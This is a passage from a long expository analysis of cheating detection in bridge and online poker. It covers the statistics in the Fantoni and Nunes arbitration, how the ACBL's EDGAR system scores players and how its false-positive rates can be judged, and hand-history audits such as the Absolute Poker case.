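The majority also objected to a later report in which Hammond left out the ambiguous cards. In his strictest calculation, he kept only cards within ten degrees of vertical or horizontal, which left 69 of 104 leads. The majority held that excluding cards was wrong because the code was supposed to apply to every lead, and because removing cards that do not fit can only raise the match rate.

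Angel Mateo Salvatierra, an expert for the players, correctly pointed out that an analyst who discarded 322 of 323 cards as ambiguous and kept one that fitted could report a perfect score. But Hammond excluded cards because of their angle, not because they failed to match the code, and the odds became less extreme as he excluded more. The chance of the pattern was 1 in 2.9 × 10^23 when he kept cards within 30 degrees of vertical or horizontal, 1 in 2.6 × 10^21 at 20 degrees and 1 in 1.9 × 10^16 at 10 degrees. His original count of 112 leads had included every diagonal card and still gave a chance of 1 in 6.75 × 10^20. The majority quoted Hammond's admission that he had forced diagonal cards into the vertical or horizontal class, but did not explain how that could have produced so strong a match.

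It could have done so if Hammond had let the code influence his doubtful decisions. Colombo's measurements limit the possible effect, since few cards lay near the middle. The players' experts also argued that measuring the angles better would cut the match rate in the investigators' larger set of 323 cards from 90.6 to 83.9 per cent. Even if each card had a 60 per cent chance of matching by luck, the chance of reaching 83.9 per cent on a set that size would be less than 1 in 10^18.

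### The doubtful fresh data

The EBL added 20 leads from the 2013 Bermuda Bowl to the 59 from the seven unused matches. Among these 20, all six vertical cards came with an unseen high honour, as did one of the fourteen horizontal cards. The arbitrators watched the Bermuda Bowl videos and found them so poor that they could hardly tell how the cards lay. Nobody had measured the angles, so the number of diagonal cards was unknown.

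That is a good reason to set aside the Bermuda Bowl leads. The majority also found all the other calculations on fresh data unreliable, but it gave no separate reason for rejecting the 59 European leads. Colombo had measured the angles in those matches, and the 59 leads were strong enough evidence without the other 20. Rejecting them is probably the weakest step in the award, since both parties agreed that fresh data were the proper test.

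### Misfits and noise

Eight of Hammond's 112 leads did not fit the code. The award calls them "false positives", although three were horizontal cards from suits with an unseen high honour. The other five were vertical cards from suits without one, and four were the singletons that Hammond had included to help the players. The majority reasoned that the player would have given his partner the wrong information on all eight leads.

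The EBL replied that the pair might have broken the code on purpose to avoid detection. This is possible, but it could excuse any number of misfits, so it adds nothing to the case. A better reply is that partner could have relied on the signal despite the errors. The leader held an unseen high honour on 40 per cent of the 112 leads overall, but on 89 per cent of those with a vertical card and under 5 per cent of those with a horizontal one. Defenders often act on much weaker clues. In Boonstra and Meester's terms, the majority treated the code as if p had to be 1.

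The Houston Astros' 2017 sign-stealing scheme in baseball shows how noisy a working code can be. The catcher uses hand signals to tell the pitcher what to throw, and a batter who knows what is coming has a large advantage. The Astros filmed the catcher's signals at their home stadium, decoded them, and banged on a trash can to tell the batter. Major League Baseball's investigators had evidence from 68 witnesses and tens of thousands of messages and other records, so proof of the scheme did not depend on statistics.

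Boonstra and Meester applied their method to a fan's database of more than 8,200 pitches, using a simple code in which silence meant a fastball and a bang meant anything else. Two games against the New York Yankees around 1 July had 267 pitches, 85 of them with bangs, and the code matched 201 of the 267. A quarter of the pitches did not fit the code, compared with 7 per cent of Hammond's leads. Some errors came from the people recording the bangs and pitches, and others from hurried decoding or from pitchers who did not throw what the catcher had asked for. Boonstra and Meester allowed for such errors by lowering p to 0.8, and reported a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10^30.

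The published ratio is ten times too large. Bangs had been rare in April and May, so Boonstra and Meester assumed that an innocent rate would be below 10 per cent and averaged only over that range, but they did not rescale the average to the shorter range. More importantly, bangs accompanied 32 per cent of the pitches in these games, and the huge ratio mostly reflects how many bangs there were rather than how well they matched the pitches. If the innocent rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, as in the bridge calculation, the ratio would be about 10^8, which is still very strong evidence even though the code was wrong a quarter of the time.

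### Did the partner use the information?

The players' evidence about the play was harder for the EBL to answer. They submitted documents listing 40 deals on which the signal would have been pointless, because partner already had the information, and nine on which partner did the opposite of what it suggested. Their bridge expert, Carlos Fernández Sanchiz, had reviewed more than 50 deals. He said that the code could not be applied on 21 of them, and that on five, no player of even average strength who had the alleged information would have defended as the pair did. The EBL's bridge expert, Bas Drijver, had called the code the best ever, but he had looked at only eight to ten of the 114 deals and could only guess why the players had ignored the code on others. The majority found Fernández more convincing.

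That is understandable, because the EBL had made the value of the code part of its case and then sent an expert who had not studied most of the deals. But this evidence concerns how useful the signal was much more than whether the leader sent it. A pair using a code would find it simpler and less conspicuous to signal on every lead, including those where partner did not need the information, than to decide each time. The nine contrary plays matter more, but how much depends on how often strong defenders go against honest signals from partner because the rest of the deal gives them a better reason. Neither side's expert appears to have given that rate. As with Reese and Schapiro, a fair test needed a comparison with other players' choices on the same deals, which can also work when nobody knows the code.

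The majority also found that the alleged code would conflict with the pair's legal signals and give partner contradictory messages. Fantoni and Nunes used Slavinsky leads, an announced system in which the leader's choice of card gives partner information about the honours in the suit. The EBL claimed that the angle of the card completed this information. The players answered that the two would conflict, because the jack counts as a high honour in Slavinsky leads but not in the alleged code. Drijver said that he was no expert on the system and could not reconcile them.

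The two signals can differ without contradicting each other. If the choice of card shows an honour and the horizontal position denies the ace, king and queen, partner can work out that the honour is the jack. The majority suggested that horizontal leads from suits with a jack might be further misfits, but under the code the EBL described, those leads should be horizontal.

The jack could also help to test an innocent explanation that the calculations don't rule out. The urn model and the likelihood ratio both compare the code with random placement, but an honest player's habit might not be random. Suppose that a player unconsciously turned low cards one way and middling cards the other. Legal lead agreements tie the choice of card to the honours behind it, so the angle would then vary with the honours without any secret arrangement. But because the angle would follow the announced system,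 it should not distinguish a suit headed by the jack from one headed by the queen. If it did, habit would be a poor explanation. The explanation also requires both players to have the same habit.

The players did not offer this explanation or any other. The EBL argued that they should have to explain the placement, because a secret code is almost impossible to prove directly. The majority rejected this argument because it found that the EBL had not shown that the placement was not random. That finding is hard to accept given the 59 leads from unused matches. The majority could more easily have defended a ruling that the placement was not random but that the EBL had not excluded every innocent cause.

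### A code that may be incomplete

Lawler told the arbitrators that the EBL might have found only part of the code. Professor Peter Buchen, the EBL's third statistical expert, agreed that their account was incomplete, since the original observations had gone beyond the opening leads. The majority held that it could not punish players on the basis of a partial code, because the real code might be quite different or might not exist.

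A known correlation still holds if a detail of the hypothesis is wrong. Woolsey's rule for singletons matched six of seven cases, which Hammond said was too few to prove it. Even if the rule is wrong, 42 of the 43 vertical leads that were not singletons came with a high honour. Similarly, an observer who had decoded only half of the Astros' signals would still have found a real code. Decoding only part of a code also usually makes the evidence look weaker, because signals that follow the unknown part seem not to fit.

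The majority's caution makes more sense as a point about fairness, because an accused player needs a definite charge to answer. If an accuser can explain each misfit by an undiscovered clause, no evidence can count against the accusation. The EBL exposed itself to this objection by describing a rule for all opening leads when its own figures showed exceptions. It could instead have alleged that the angle carried information about high honours, and stated an error rate. The players could have tested that claim, and the fifteen diagonal cards and eight misfits would not have contradicted it.

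The majority gave little weight to the EBL's other evidence. The American Contract Bridge League had expelled the pair in 2016, but according to the award, that was for a different code, made up of noises and the spacing of bidding cards. Two German players who had admitted cheating had called Fantoni and Nunes a "dirty pair", but this was hearsay and concerned yet another suspected code, at a tournament in 2007. The American finding may well have been right, but it could not show that the pair signalled with their leads in Opatija.

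The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the appeal but stressed that it had not found the players "innocent of any wrongdoing". The European Bridge League had failed to prove this charge with this evidence, and better data might lead to a different result. The League also had to pay 80 per cent of the arbitration costs, according to its *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018).

### After the award

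The EBL did not appeal to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, where the grounds of appeal were extremely narrow. The majority rejected the statistics in this case as unreliable but did not rule that statistical evidence could never be enough. Aubry went further, concluding in the letter that claims against cheats "cannot be based only on statistics". Under the revised Law 89, statistical evidence can be enough.

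Aubry also pointed out that players take part in EBL championships by invitation, so an acquittal gave nobody a right to enter. He wrote in Neapolitan Club's *EBL President speaks about Fantoni and Nunes’ Case* that the EBL would accept neither man before 9 April 2019. Neapolitan Club reported that the appeal tribunal of the Italian federation, FIGB, accepted the players' appeal against their suspension in Italy. The pair had promised not to play together again, without admitting any wrongdoing. In the separate American case, an appeals committee upheld their expulsion and the loss of all their American titles and ranking points, according to a statement that Neapolitan Club reprinted.

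In 2021 FIGB included Fantoni in Italy's team for the European qualifying event for the world championships. All thirty opposing teams forfeited their matches against Italy in protest, according to *European zonal qualifiers results* by CBAI, the Irish federation. IBPA, the bridge journalists' association, reported that Italy received 12 points for each forfeit and finished third without playing a card. FIGB called the boycott unacceptable (Neapolitan Club, *EBL Qualifier*, 2021), but the chairman of the English Bridge Union congratulated the countries that had shown their displeasure, in a statement published by Neapolitan Club (2021).

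Fantoni still competes in Italy. In March 2026 his team won silver in the national men's team championship, according to FIGB's *Lo scudetto a Caré* (2026).

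## EDGAR: finding colluding bridge pairs from their decisions

In 2020 the pandemic moved tournament bridge to websites such as Bridge Base Online (BBO), where people played from home and no director could watch them. Top players, league officials and data analysts described a surge in cheating, according to the University of Cincinnati's *After year of ‘rampant’ cheating, elite bridge tries to clean up* (2021), which summarizes a New York Times report.

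CBAI's *Cheating 2021* (2021) warned Irish players against telephoning their partners during play, or sitting in the same house and showing each other their cards. It also warned against logging in a second time as a spectator, or kibitzer, to see all four hands, and against getting somebody else to watch and pass on what they see. The English Bridge Union banned a player who had watched through a second account between March and June 2020, according to a ruling quoted in the forum thread *BBO,ACBL, and the C word acbl hearings* (2020). This "self-kibitzing" needs no accomplice, so it is not collusion.

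When online partners collude by telephone, there is no cough or crookedly placed card to film. But the website stores every bid and every card played, so an investigator can check whether a player's decisions were too good for the information that player was allowed to have.

### Two lists of actions

Yan (2010), in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, gave an early statement of the idea. At that time the managers of bridge sites relied mainly on tips from players, because expert committees could not read the records of thousands of games a day. Yan, a computer scientist, proposed a program that would make two lists for each important decision. The first, H, contains the actions that a player could justify from their own cards and the bidding. The second, C, contains those that they could justify if they also knew their partner's cards. The program flags an action *a* if it appears only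 on the second list:

*a* is in C, and *a* is not in H.

Yan's example comes from a real online session. North held six spades headed by the ace, king and jack, but only two diamonds. South held three spades headed by the queen, three low hearts, five diamonds headed by the ace and jack, and two low clubs. South passed and West bid one heart. North doubled, which at this stage asks partner to choose a suit. East raised to two hearts, South bid two spades, and everyone else passed.

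The program first analyzes the auction from South's seat. West's bid shows at least five hearts and East's raise at least three. South has three more, so North has at most two and wants South to bid their best suit, which is diamonds. Yan's first list therefore contains only the bid of three diamonds. The program then considers North's cards as well. The partners have nine spades between them and only seven diamonds, so the second list contains the bid of two spades. The program flags South's actual bid because it is on the second list but not the first.

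The example also shows how hard it is to write the first list. North's double suggests some length in spades, and two spades is a level lower than three diamonds, so some honest players would bid two spades with three good spades, hoping that North had four. If the program's author considers that reasonable, the bid is no longer suspicious.

Yan gave a separate rule for penalty doubles, which increase the opponents' penalty if their contract fails. A declarer at level *n* has promised 6 + *n* tricks, so the defenders need 8 − *n* to defeat the contract. The program flags the double if the doubler could not count that many tricks from their own hand and the bidding, but could if they also saw partner's cards. For example, the defenders need four tricks to defeat four spades, so a double is suspicious if the doubler has only two likely tricks and partner happens to hold the other two.

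Yan warned against calling anyone a cheat after one or two such decisions, since the player might have gambled, clicked on the wrong card or found a brilliant play. An action that makes sense for a beginner may also look absurd coming from an expert. The program would therefore need a model of human players at each skill level, and the bridge programs of 2010 could not provide one.

### Guesses that come out right too often

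Later investigators largely avoided this problem by choosing decisions where they could estimate how often an honest player would succeed. Nicolas Hammond, one of the European Bridge League's experts in the Fantoni and Nunes case, published *Detecting Cheating at Bridge* in 2019. According to a forum review by hrothgar (2019), he argued that code-breaking is inadequate against cheats who keep changing their methods, and looked for pairs who guessed right too often. For example, a defender may have to switch to one of two suits when neither their own cards nor the dummy's differ between the two. An honest defender will be right about half the time.

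A group of leading players used the same idea in a 2020 report accusing a world-class player of cheating. *The amount of luck in competitive bridge* (Chiu, 2020) explains the report's method without judging the accusation. The group classed about 15 per cent of deals as luck deals, where the result depended on an even guess. Honest players should win about as many of these as they lose, while cheats should win far more. Cheats should also choose the inferior play unusually often on deals where it happens to work.

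The chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 50-50 guesses right by luck is about 1 in 25,000. If 15 per cent of deals contain such a guess, collecting 100 of them takes about 670 deals. The chance of getting at least 60 right by luck is much higher, about 1 in 35, so more than 2,000 out of 80,000 honest players would do it.

Another member of the forum objected that no federation could make it an offence to defend better than Lauria and Versace, a famous Italian pair. This is a good objection to judging players on their overall results, but a weaker one to judging them on even guesses, which skill cannot improve. It is hard to tell which guesses are even, though, because an expert may find a clue in the bidding that the analyst missed.

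An analyst who chooses the test deals after seeing the results can also favour one side without meaning to. hrothgar suggested inspecting a tournament's deals before anyone plays them, choosing which to use, and predicting which pairs will do unusually well. This would supply the fresh data that both sides wanted in the Fantoni and Nunes case.

### Comparing players with themselves

*Cheating Detection*, a September 2021 editorial in The Bridge World by the economist and expert player Richard Zeckhauser, proposed another way to allow for skill, which is to compare a pair's bidding and defence with its play as declarer. A declarer can already see partner's cards on the table, so a secret message from partner would add little. If two players bid and defend like champions but play like average club members as declarer, they may be exchanging information.

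A large gap is only a reason to look further, because some honest pairs have excellent bidding agreements and some people are better at defence. An investigator therefore needs to know how large the gap usually is among honest pairs of the same standard. The comparison also misses self-kibitzers, because seeing the opponents' cards would improve their declarer play too. Zeckhauser noted that organisers had by then excluded self-kibitzing from most high-level online events, which left collusion as the main concern.

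To detect self-kibitzing, investigators can compare a player's results in events that allowed spectators with the same player's results in events that didn't. In a column for BBO, Sarah Bell, who chaired the English Bridge Union's online investigation team, describes making such comparisons. The team also used tens of thousands of hands to calculate how often honest volunteers found the best opening lead. Their success rate correlated closely with their grade in the Union's ranking system, so the team could compare a suspect with honest players of similar ability.

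Zeckhauser wanted a computer to choose whom to investigate, much as the US tax authority scores returns to select people for audit. Humans would still have to decide guilt. The first response would be to tell a pair that its results looked suspicious, or to encourage it to stop playing for a while. A second, separate system could check anyone the first had flagged.

### How EDGAR scores a player

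The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) had announced a tool of this kind, called EDGAR, by spring 2022. Brian Platnick and Franco Baseggio developed it for the EDGAR Association, a non-profit independent of the ACBL. The name stands for "Everyone Deserves a Game Above Reproach" and honours Edgar Kaplan. *About EDGAR* (EDGAR Association, 2023) calls him the father of modern bridge ethics. In January 2024, the ACBL's board voted to allow computer-based detection in online games from 1 February, according to Zayac (2024), an ACBL director.

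EDGAR consists of many "detectors", each a set of rules for one kind of decision. The rules select the relevant deals and classify each result as a hit (incriminating), a miss (absolving) or, in some detectors, neutral. EDGAR Association's *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?* says that the software uses no artificial intelligence and that a bridge player can follow its logic without knowing statistics.

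Kit Woolsey, who had tested the Fantoni and Nunes code, suggested one detector. It looks at opening leads against a trump contract from a suit where the leader has the king but no honour next to it. This lead tends to work well if partner has the ace or queen, and may give declarer an easy trick if not. A player who makes these leads and nearly always finds partner with the ace or queen has either been very lucky or known where those cards were. EDGAR also considers whether the lead was normal. For example, almost anyone would lead a suit that their partner had bid.

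Another detector covers "weird leads", such as a low card from a suit headed by the ace and queen against a trump contract. ACBL District 11's *Computer Based Cheating Detection* (2025) reproduces figures on weird leads from an article by Platnick, Baseggio and Andrew Yeckel. The weakest players make one in about 40 opportunities and the strongest in about 1,700. These leads fail about 52 per cent of the time whatever the player's ability, because success depends on cards in partner's hand that the leader cannot see. Cheats make weird leads more often than honest players, and their weird leads fail much less often.

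This detector can therefore distinguish cheats from beginners, whose strange leads soon become evidence of honesty because they miss more often. As a hypothetical example, if colluders missed on only 20 per cent of their weird leads, each hit would be 0.80/0.48, or about 1.7, times as probable from a colluder as from an honest player. Each miss would be 0.20/0.52, or about 0.4, times as probable. A player with sixteen hits and four misses would have a likelihood ratio of about 78 to 1 in favour of collusion. Ten hits and ten misses would give a ratio of about 85 to 1 in favour of honesty.

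The main opening-lead detector gives more weight to leads that gain or lose a lot relative to the plausible alternatives. It leaves out trump leads, which its developers found too complicated to judge in the same way. Another detector counts defenders' errors in leading to the second and later tricks. It defines an error by double-dummy analysis, which calculates the best play with all four hands visible. Honest defenders often make such errors because they cannot see all four hands.

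EDGAR combines these results over hundreds or thousands of deals and compares how well they fit normal play with how well they fit collusion. This resembles the likelihood ratio that Boonstra and Meester calculated, except that EDGAR gives no probability of guilt. It judges each decision crudely and relies on having many of them, whereas Yan's proposal involves modeling everything a player could reasonably have done.

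### How the developers tested it

Each detector goes through three checks, according to the EDGAR Association (2023). The developers first run it on a small group of known cheats, mostly from the ACBL's list of members under discipline, and an equal number of pairs they believe are innocent. It must separate most of the cheats from most of the others. The developers then read a large sample of its ratings, deal by deal, to check that it is not responding to an innocent player's style, expert play or beginners' mistakes. Finally, they run it on thousands of pairs and investigate any that stand out. When they first built EDGAR, human investigators agreed with every flag at this stage.

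Bell's column explains how to use a player's hands to tell style from inside knowledge. A player who often takes unusual actions that sometimes work and sometimes fail is probably honest. Bidding recklessly only when partner has excellent support suggests inside knowledge.

The developers also tested whether EDGAR would mistake success for cheating. They could find no pair that had won dozens of online regional events, so they combined winning sessions from different pairs into an artificial pair called "Frankenstein". In EDGAR's results, winners who had not cheated still looked honest, and cheats looked like cheats whether they won or lost.

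These tests are sensible but limited. Nobody can be sure that the players in the innocent group never cheated. The convicted players were probably among the more blatant cheats, so catching them does not show how many careful ones EDGAR would miss. An investigator who knows that the software has flagged a pair will also expect to find cheating. The English team reduced bias by having several analysts read hundreds of hands separately before comparing conclusions. Bell suggested going further by removing the names, shuffling the hands and mixing in hands from players nobody suspected. If investigators concluded that those players had cheated too, the organisers would know how much to discount their judgement.

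In *Letter from ACBL September 2024*, Bronia Jenkins, the ACBL's executive director, told members that EDGAR's accuracy "exceeds 99.9%" but did not define accuracy (Jenkins, 2024). The figure could mean that fewer than one honest player in a thousand gets flagged, or that fewer than one flag in a thousand is wrong. The two differ greatly if collusion is rare.

### Rare collusion and false flags

Suppose a federation screens 10,000 pairs with a test that catches 80 per cent of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest ones. These rates are made up, not EDGAR's. If 1 per cent of the pairs are colluding, the test will flag 80 of the 100 colluding pairs and about 50 of the 9,900 honest pairs. If only 0.1 per cent are colluding, it will flag 8 of the 10 colluding pairs, but still about 50 honest ones.

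| Base rate of collusion | Colluding pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | about 48 | 89% |
| 1% | 80 | about 50 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The same positive result is therefore much more convincing in a group where cheating is common. In his slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan puts the rate of cheating in face-to-face chess at about 1 in 5,000 and recommends a second opinion after a positive test.

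A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, repeating the bridge test on the 58 flagged pairs would then leave about six colluding pairs and probably no honest ones. Using new deals would clear honest pairs who had been lucky, but not those whose odd style the test mistakes for collusion, because they would play the new deals in the same way. A differently designed test or a careful reader would be more useful for those pairs.

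### Two thousand red reports

EDGAR sorts players into green (not cheating), yellow (needing further review) and red (cheating beyond reasonable doubt). An analyst from the EDGAR Association reviews each red report before it goes to the ACBL, and can downgrade it. Sealy (2024) reported in *EDGAR Update* that the ACBL screened 7,226 players in the first six weekly runs and found 96 reds.

By 30 June 2026 it had screened 80,521 people, completing its review of everyone who had played online between 2020 and 1 February 2024. Sealy (2026), in *CBCD Update*, reports 1,183 reds among the players the ACBL had chosen to screen and 914 among their partners and their partners' partners. Together they make up 2.6 per cent of those screened, although the ACBL later downgraded a few of them.

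The share of red results depended heavily on whom the ACBL screened. Of 4,858 players screened in November 2024, 9.1 per cent came back red, compared with 2.0 per cent in a run that February, according to the ACBL's *July CDR Changes and CBCD Update Summary* (2025). The ACBL had given early attention to players named in complaints, known as player memos. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it screened 39,253 people, mostly chosen at random, and only 1.1 per cent were red. Complaints therefore seem to have helped by directing EDGAR towards a group in which cheating was more common.

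Between February and June 2026, Sealy's totals grew by 29,726 people and only 119 reds, or 0.4 per cent, before counting partners. Even if all 119 were innocent, EDGAR would have wrongly flagged at most about 0.4 per cent of this group. The rate could be higher among frequent players if many of the others had played too few deals for EDGAR to judge.

The limit does not show that the 119 reds are reliable. About 30 of them would be innocent if EDGAR wrongly flagged one honest player in a thousand, and about three if it wrongly flagged one in ten thousand. The ACBL needs to know the false positive rate to within a small fraction of a per cent, and a check on a few dozen known cheats and honest pairs is too small to measure it that precisely.

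### Penalties and arbitration

When the ACBL introduced EDGAR, it compared the project to a police radar gun that would lead to a "cheating ticket" and a small suspension (ACBL, *EDGAR 2022 Summer National Board Report*, 2022). Penalties now depend largely on masterpoints, the credits players earn over a lifetime of good results. Less experienced players may receive an official warning, which counts as the first of two strikes towards expulsion. Others can accept a standard "fast-track" penalty, negotiate, or go to the Institute for Bridge Arbitration, where panels of expert players make the final decision.

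In July 2025 the ACBL reduced penalties for people who had cheated only in 2020 and 2021 and could show convincingly that they had stopped. Most of those with fewer than 5,000 masterpoints would receive a warning, and the rest a 60-day suspension. The ACBL also let suspended players enter some club games, without earning masterpoints, if the club manager agreed. It was stricter with two repeat offenders who had already served a suspension for online cheating. It suspended them until it could hold a hearing, and both then resigned (White, 2026, *Spring 2026 ACBL Board Report*). This range of responses is close to what Zeckhauser had proposed.

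By June 2026 the ACBL had charged or warned 2,012 players. There were 665 warnings and 1,133 fast-track penalties, but only 52 players had their cases resolved through the Institute. In the four cases it had decided since February, arbitrators found six players responsible and two not responsible.

The small number of contested cases is weak evidence that the flags were right. Ray Yuenger, an ACBL member who has written about the process, argued that the shock of being charged, the costs and the threat of a heavier penalty discouraged people from choosing arbitration. The filing fee was $900. An honest player might reasonably accept a warning or a short suspension to avoid the cost and the risk of a heavier penalty.

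The arbitrators' decisions do not test EDGAR directly either. In December 2024, Mark Friedlander of the Institute wrote that the ACBL had not used EDGAR's statistics as evidence at the hearings. The ACBL's National Recorder picked out dozens of the accused pair's deals that implied cheating. Friedlander reported that players had blamed luck, wrong clicks and superior bidding methods, and that the arbitrators had rejected every such explanation after examining the hands.

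Expert arbitrators can understand these deals, and the accused can answer them one by one. But the accuser has chosen the deals, which was also a weakness of the lists in the Reese and Schapiro case. The EDGAR Association considers the total over many deals far more reliable than a handful of striking ones. A hearing could combine the strengths of both approaches if the rule for choosing deals were set in advance and the arbitrators saw every deal that met it, including those that favour the accused.

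Friedlander also described a range of offenders. Some were experienced pairs who shared information to win masterpoints. Others were confused, often elderly people for whom online bridge did not seem quite real. EDGAR cannot distinguish these groups by their decisions, and the ACBL's rules did not let the arbitrators punish them differently.

### How much to reveal

Zeckhauser thought a detection system should be secret so that cheats could not evade it. But according to ACBL District 17's *Introducing Edgar* (2022), one of the ACBL's initial goals was to give statisticians, programmers and anyone else access to the algorithm so that they could check it. Platnick and Baseggio have published articles on how individual detectors work, but the ACBL's general description of EDGAR omits the weights.

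A cheat who knows about the weird-lead detector can stop making weird leads, but then loses whatever those leads would have gained. The cheat must also avoid being right too often on ordinary guesses, which means sometimes choosing a card they know is wrong. Publishing the main detectors therefore helps cheats less than it might seem. Publishing the exceptions is more dangerous, because a pair that knows which leads or auctions EDGAR ignores can save its signals for those.

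Because EDGAR's weights are secret, an accused player cannot challenge them. Expert players who studied EDGAR have vouched for it. One of them, quoted by the EDGAR Association (2023), thought it might miss some guilty players but wrote that "if EDGAR says a pair cheated, that pair cheated." A published error rate from a blind test would be better evidence than an endorsement, and would reveal nothing about how to evade the detectors.

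### Cheats who hold back

Cheats can also avoid detection by using their information less often. A player who cheats on two in five 50-50 guesses and guesses honestly on the rest will be right about 70 per cent of the time. One who cheats on one in five will be right about 60 per cent of the time. Halving the advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of guesses needed to detect it, so about 240 correct guesses out of 400 are as unlikely by luck as 70 out of 100. If such guesses arise on 15 per cent of deals, 400 of them take some 2,700 deals, which is more than many pairs will ever play together.

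Cheats could also signal only when two or more leads are almost equally attractive, as one forum member suggested in reply to gwnn's (2015) proposal in *High throughput cheating filter?*. Such a pair would always find the winning lead in these cases and make the normal lead everywhere else. Players at other tables would have made each of these winning leads too, so no single deal would look odd. Yan's two-list test would miss the pair because all its leads are on the honest list. Counting its successful guesses could still catch it, given enough deals.

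In the forum thread *Bridge in North America*, one player suspected that EDGAR was catching only the most egregious cheats and asked whether the ACBL would lower the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more colluders but also produce more false positives, especially among the randomly chosen players, few of whom had been classed as red. The ACBL plans instead to re-examine the players it classed as yellow, and people who have returned after a suspension or received a warning.

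## Online poker: hand-history audits and the collusion table

An online poker room must first work out which of its thousands of customers are secretly partners. But its servers deal the cards, so it knows every player's hole cards, including those folded without being shown. Its main evidence is the hand history, the full record of the cards, bets and actions in one hand.

### How partners make money

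Sharing hole cards improves a player's estimate of the odds. Suppose a player holds two hearts and the first three shared cards include two more. One more heart makes a flush, five cards of one suit, which usually wins. Nine of the 47 cards the player cannot see are hearts, so the flush arrives by the last card about 35 per cent of the time. The chance drops to 29 per cent if a partner reports having folded two hearts, and rises to 36 per cent if the partner folded none. The report changes the right decision only when it was close, so the profit from a single hand is usually small.

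Partners can also take turns raising to force other players out. *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, describes a pair with one strong hand and one weak one who raise and re-raise each other until everyone with a middling hand has folded. The weak partner then folds, and the strong one collects the pot, including whatever the others had already bet. A player acting alone would have folded the weak hand at the start.

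Soft play and chip dumping mostly move money within the partnership. If one player goes easy on a partner, the partner saves the money that the first player would have won. The pair gains when the arrangement hurts somebody else. For example, a tournament player can lose chips on purpose to save a partner from elimination, so that other players go out first. In cash games, partners can use chip dumping to divide their profits or move money to another account.

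Colluding players need a covert signal during the game only to tell each other their cards. Two players can agree beforehand to raise whenever the other does, whatever they hold, and then need no further communication. They may also talk in the same room or by telephone, which the poker site cannot monitor.

### What a room keeps and looks for

Great Britain's Gambling Commission covers collusion in standard 11 of its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*. Operators must take measures to deter, prevent and detect collusion and cheating, keep a record of relevant activities, and be able to suspend accounts. They must also monitor whether their procedures work.

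The accompanying guidance suggests recording who played at which tables, how much each account won from and lost to others, and every bet or action. It lists what to look for, where appropriate: players who often share tables, players from the same address at one table, suspicious patterns such as chip dumping, and unusual playing statistics. Operators should investigate customers' complaints. When they close an account after an investigation, they should keep the evidence and note whether a customer's complaint prompted the investigation.

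The guidance sets no thresholds, and each clue has innocent explanations. The same people keep meeting at the highest stakes because so few play there, flatmates share an address, and beginners make strange bets. A shared address becomes much more suspicious if the two players also never bet strongly against each other. Partners who live in different cities will not share an address.

Large rooms combine software with human reviewers. PartyPoker feeds every hand through an in-house tool that flags suspect ones for specialists in each form of poker, according to *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?*. WPT Global had about 50 data analysts, poker experts and former professionals watching its alerts in shifts around the clock, its president said in *How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game Integrity in Online Poker*. Both descriptions come from the rooms themselves, which have an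 interest in reassuring customers.

Rooms also rely on tips. ACR Poker said information from players led it to ban eight accounts for collusion. It then banned 25 more "as a precaution" because of suspicious activities and ties to the first eight. Following ties can uncover the rest of a ring, but banning accounts because of them may also catch a colluder's honest friend. The room announced these bans along with a ban on virtual machines, which can hide which computer a player is using, and remote-viewing tools, which can let someone else watch the screen.

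On 14 October 2025, a player called RealOA won a GGPoker tournament while sharing his screen with Ren "Tony" Lin, a paid ambassador for the site who was not at the table. Buzzcut, who finished third, exposed the secret help by publishing screenshots and private messages. Lin admitted giving advice during play and apologised, and the organisers of a live tournament series in Cyprus disqualified him, according to Particle News. RealOA returned most of the $346,903 prize. The partnership would have been hard to find in the hand histories, because good advice looks like good play and one final table provides few hands.

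Evidence of larger rings is usually weaker. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes how a forum user reported more than 130 suspected bots, or automated players, on WPT Global, and the site eventually banned many of the accounts. One person running several bots at a table could easily have them share information about their cards, but the bans show only that the site objected to the accounts, not that they colluded.

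### Absolute Poker

Customers started the best-documented audits of hand histories. In August 2007, Todd Witteles, a professional player, lost $15,000 on the site Absolute Poker to a newcomer called Greycat, who made huge bets on weak hands and kept winning. The following month, Marco Johnson reached the final of a tournament with a $1,000 entry fee and lost to a player called Potripper. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that Potripper won all twenty hands the two played against each other and collected $428,520.

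If each hand were an even bet, the chance of winning twenty in a row would be about one in a million. But an aggressive player whose opponent keeps folding might win 70 per cent of hands, and would then win twenty in a row about once in 1,250 attempts. To tell aggression from inside knowledge, an investigator needs to see which cards Johnson folded and which he played.

Johnson asked Absolute Poker for his hand histories. A player normally receives only their own hole cards and those that opponents showed, but the site sent a 65,000-line spreadsheet with everyone's hole cards. The spreadsheet also contained the email and internet addresses of people who had observed the tables, according to The Register (2007). Schneier's *Cheating in Online Poker* puts "accidentally" in quotation marks when describing how the site sent it.

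Johnson set the file aside at first. Other players later wrote software to decode it and compared each decision with the hidden cards. Serge Ravitch, a lawyer turned professional player who helped to analyse the records, said in CBS News' *How Online Gamblers Unmasked Cheaters* (2008) that the player using one suspect account went all in, betting everything, when the opponent was bluffing and folded when the opponent had a strong hand. A skilled player often gets such decisions right but cannot do so every time.

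Michael Josem, an Australian computer security expert, used the file to reconstruct hands as the cheat would have seen them. He calculated that the cheat's win rate was about 15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results normally spread) above the average. Josem compared this with winning a one-in-a-million jackpot six times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10^36. On a normal bell curve, the probability of a result 15 standard deviations above the average is far lower, about 1 in 3 × 10^50. Neither probability can be taken literally, because a few very large pots can dominate poker results and the bell curve describes such extremes badly. But luck is not a plausible explanation for a result anywhere near this large.

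Cheats who realise they are winning too quickly may start losing on purpose, but that can also give them away. iTnews' *Poker boss accused of cheating* reports that a player looked just as suspicious when betting on hands that could not win.

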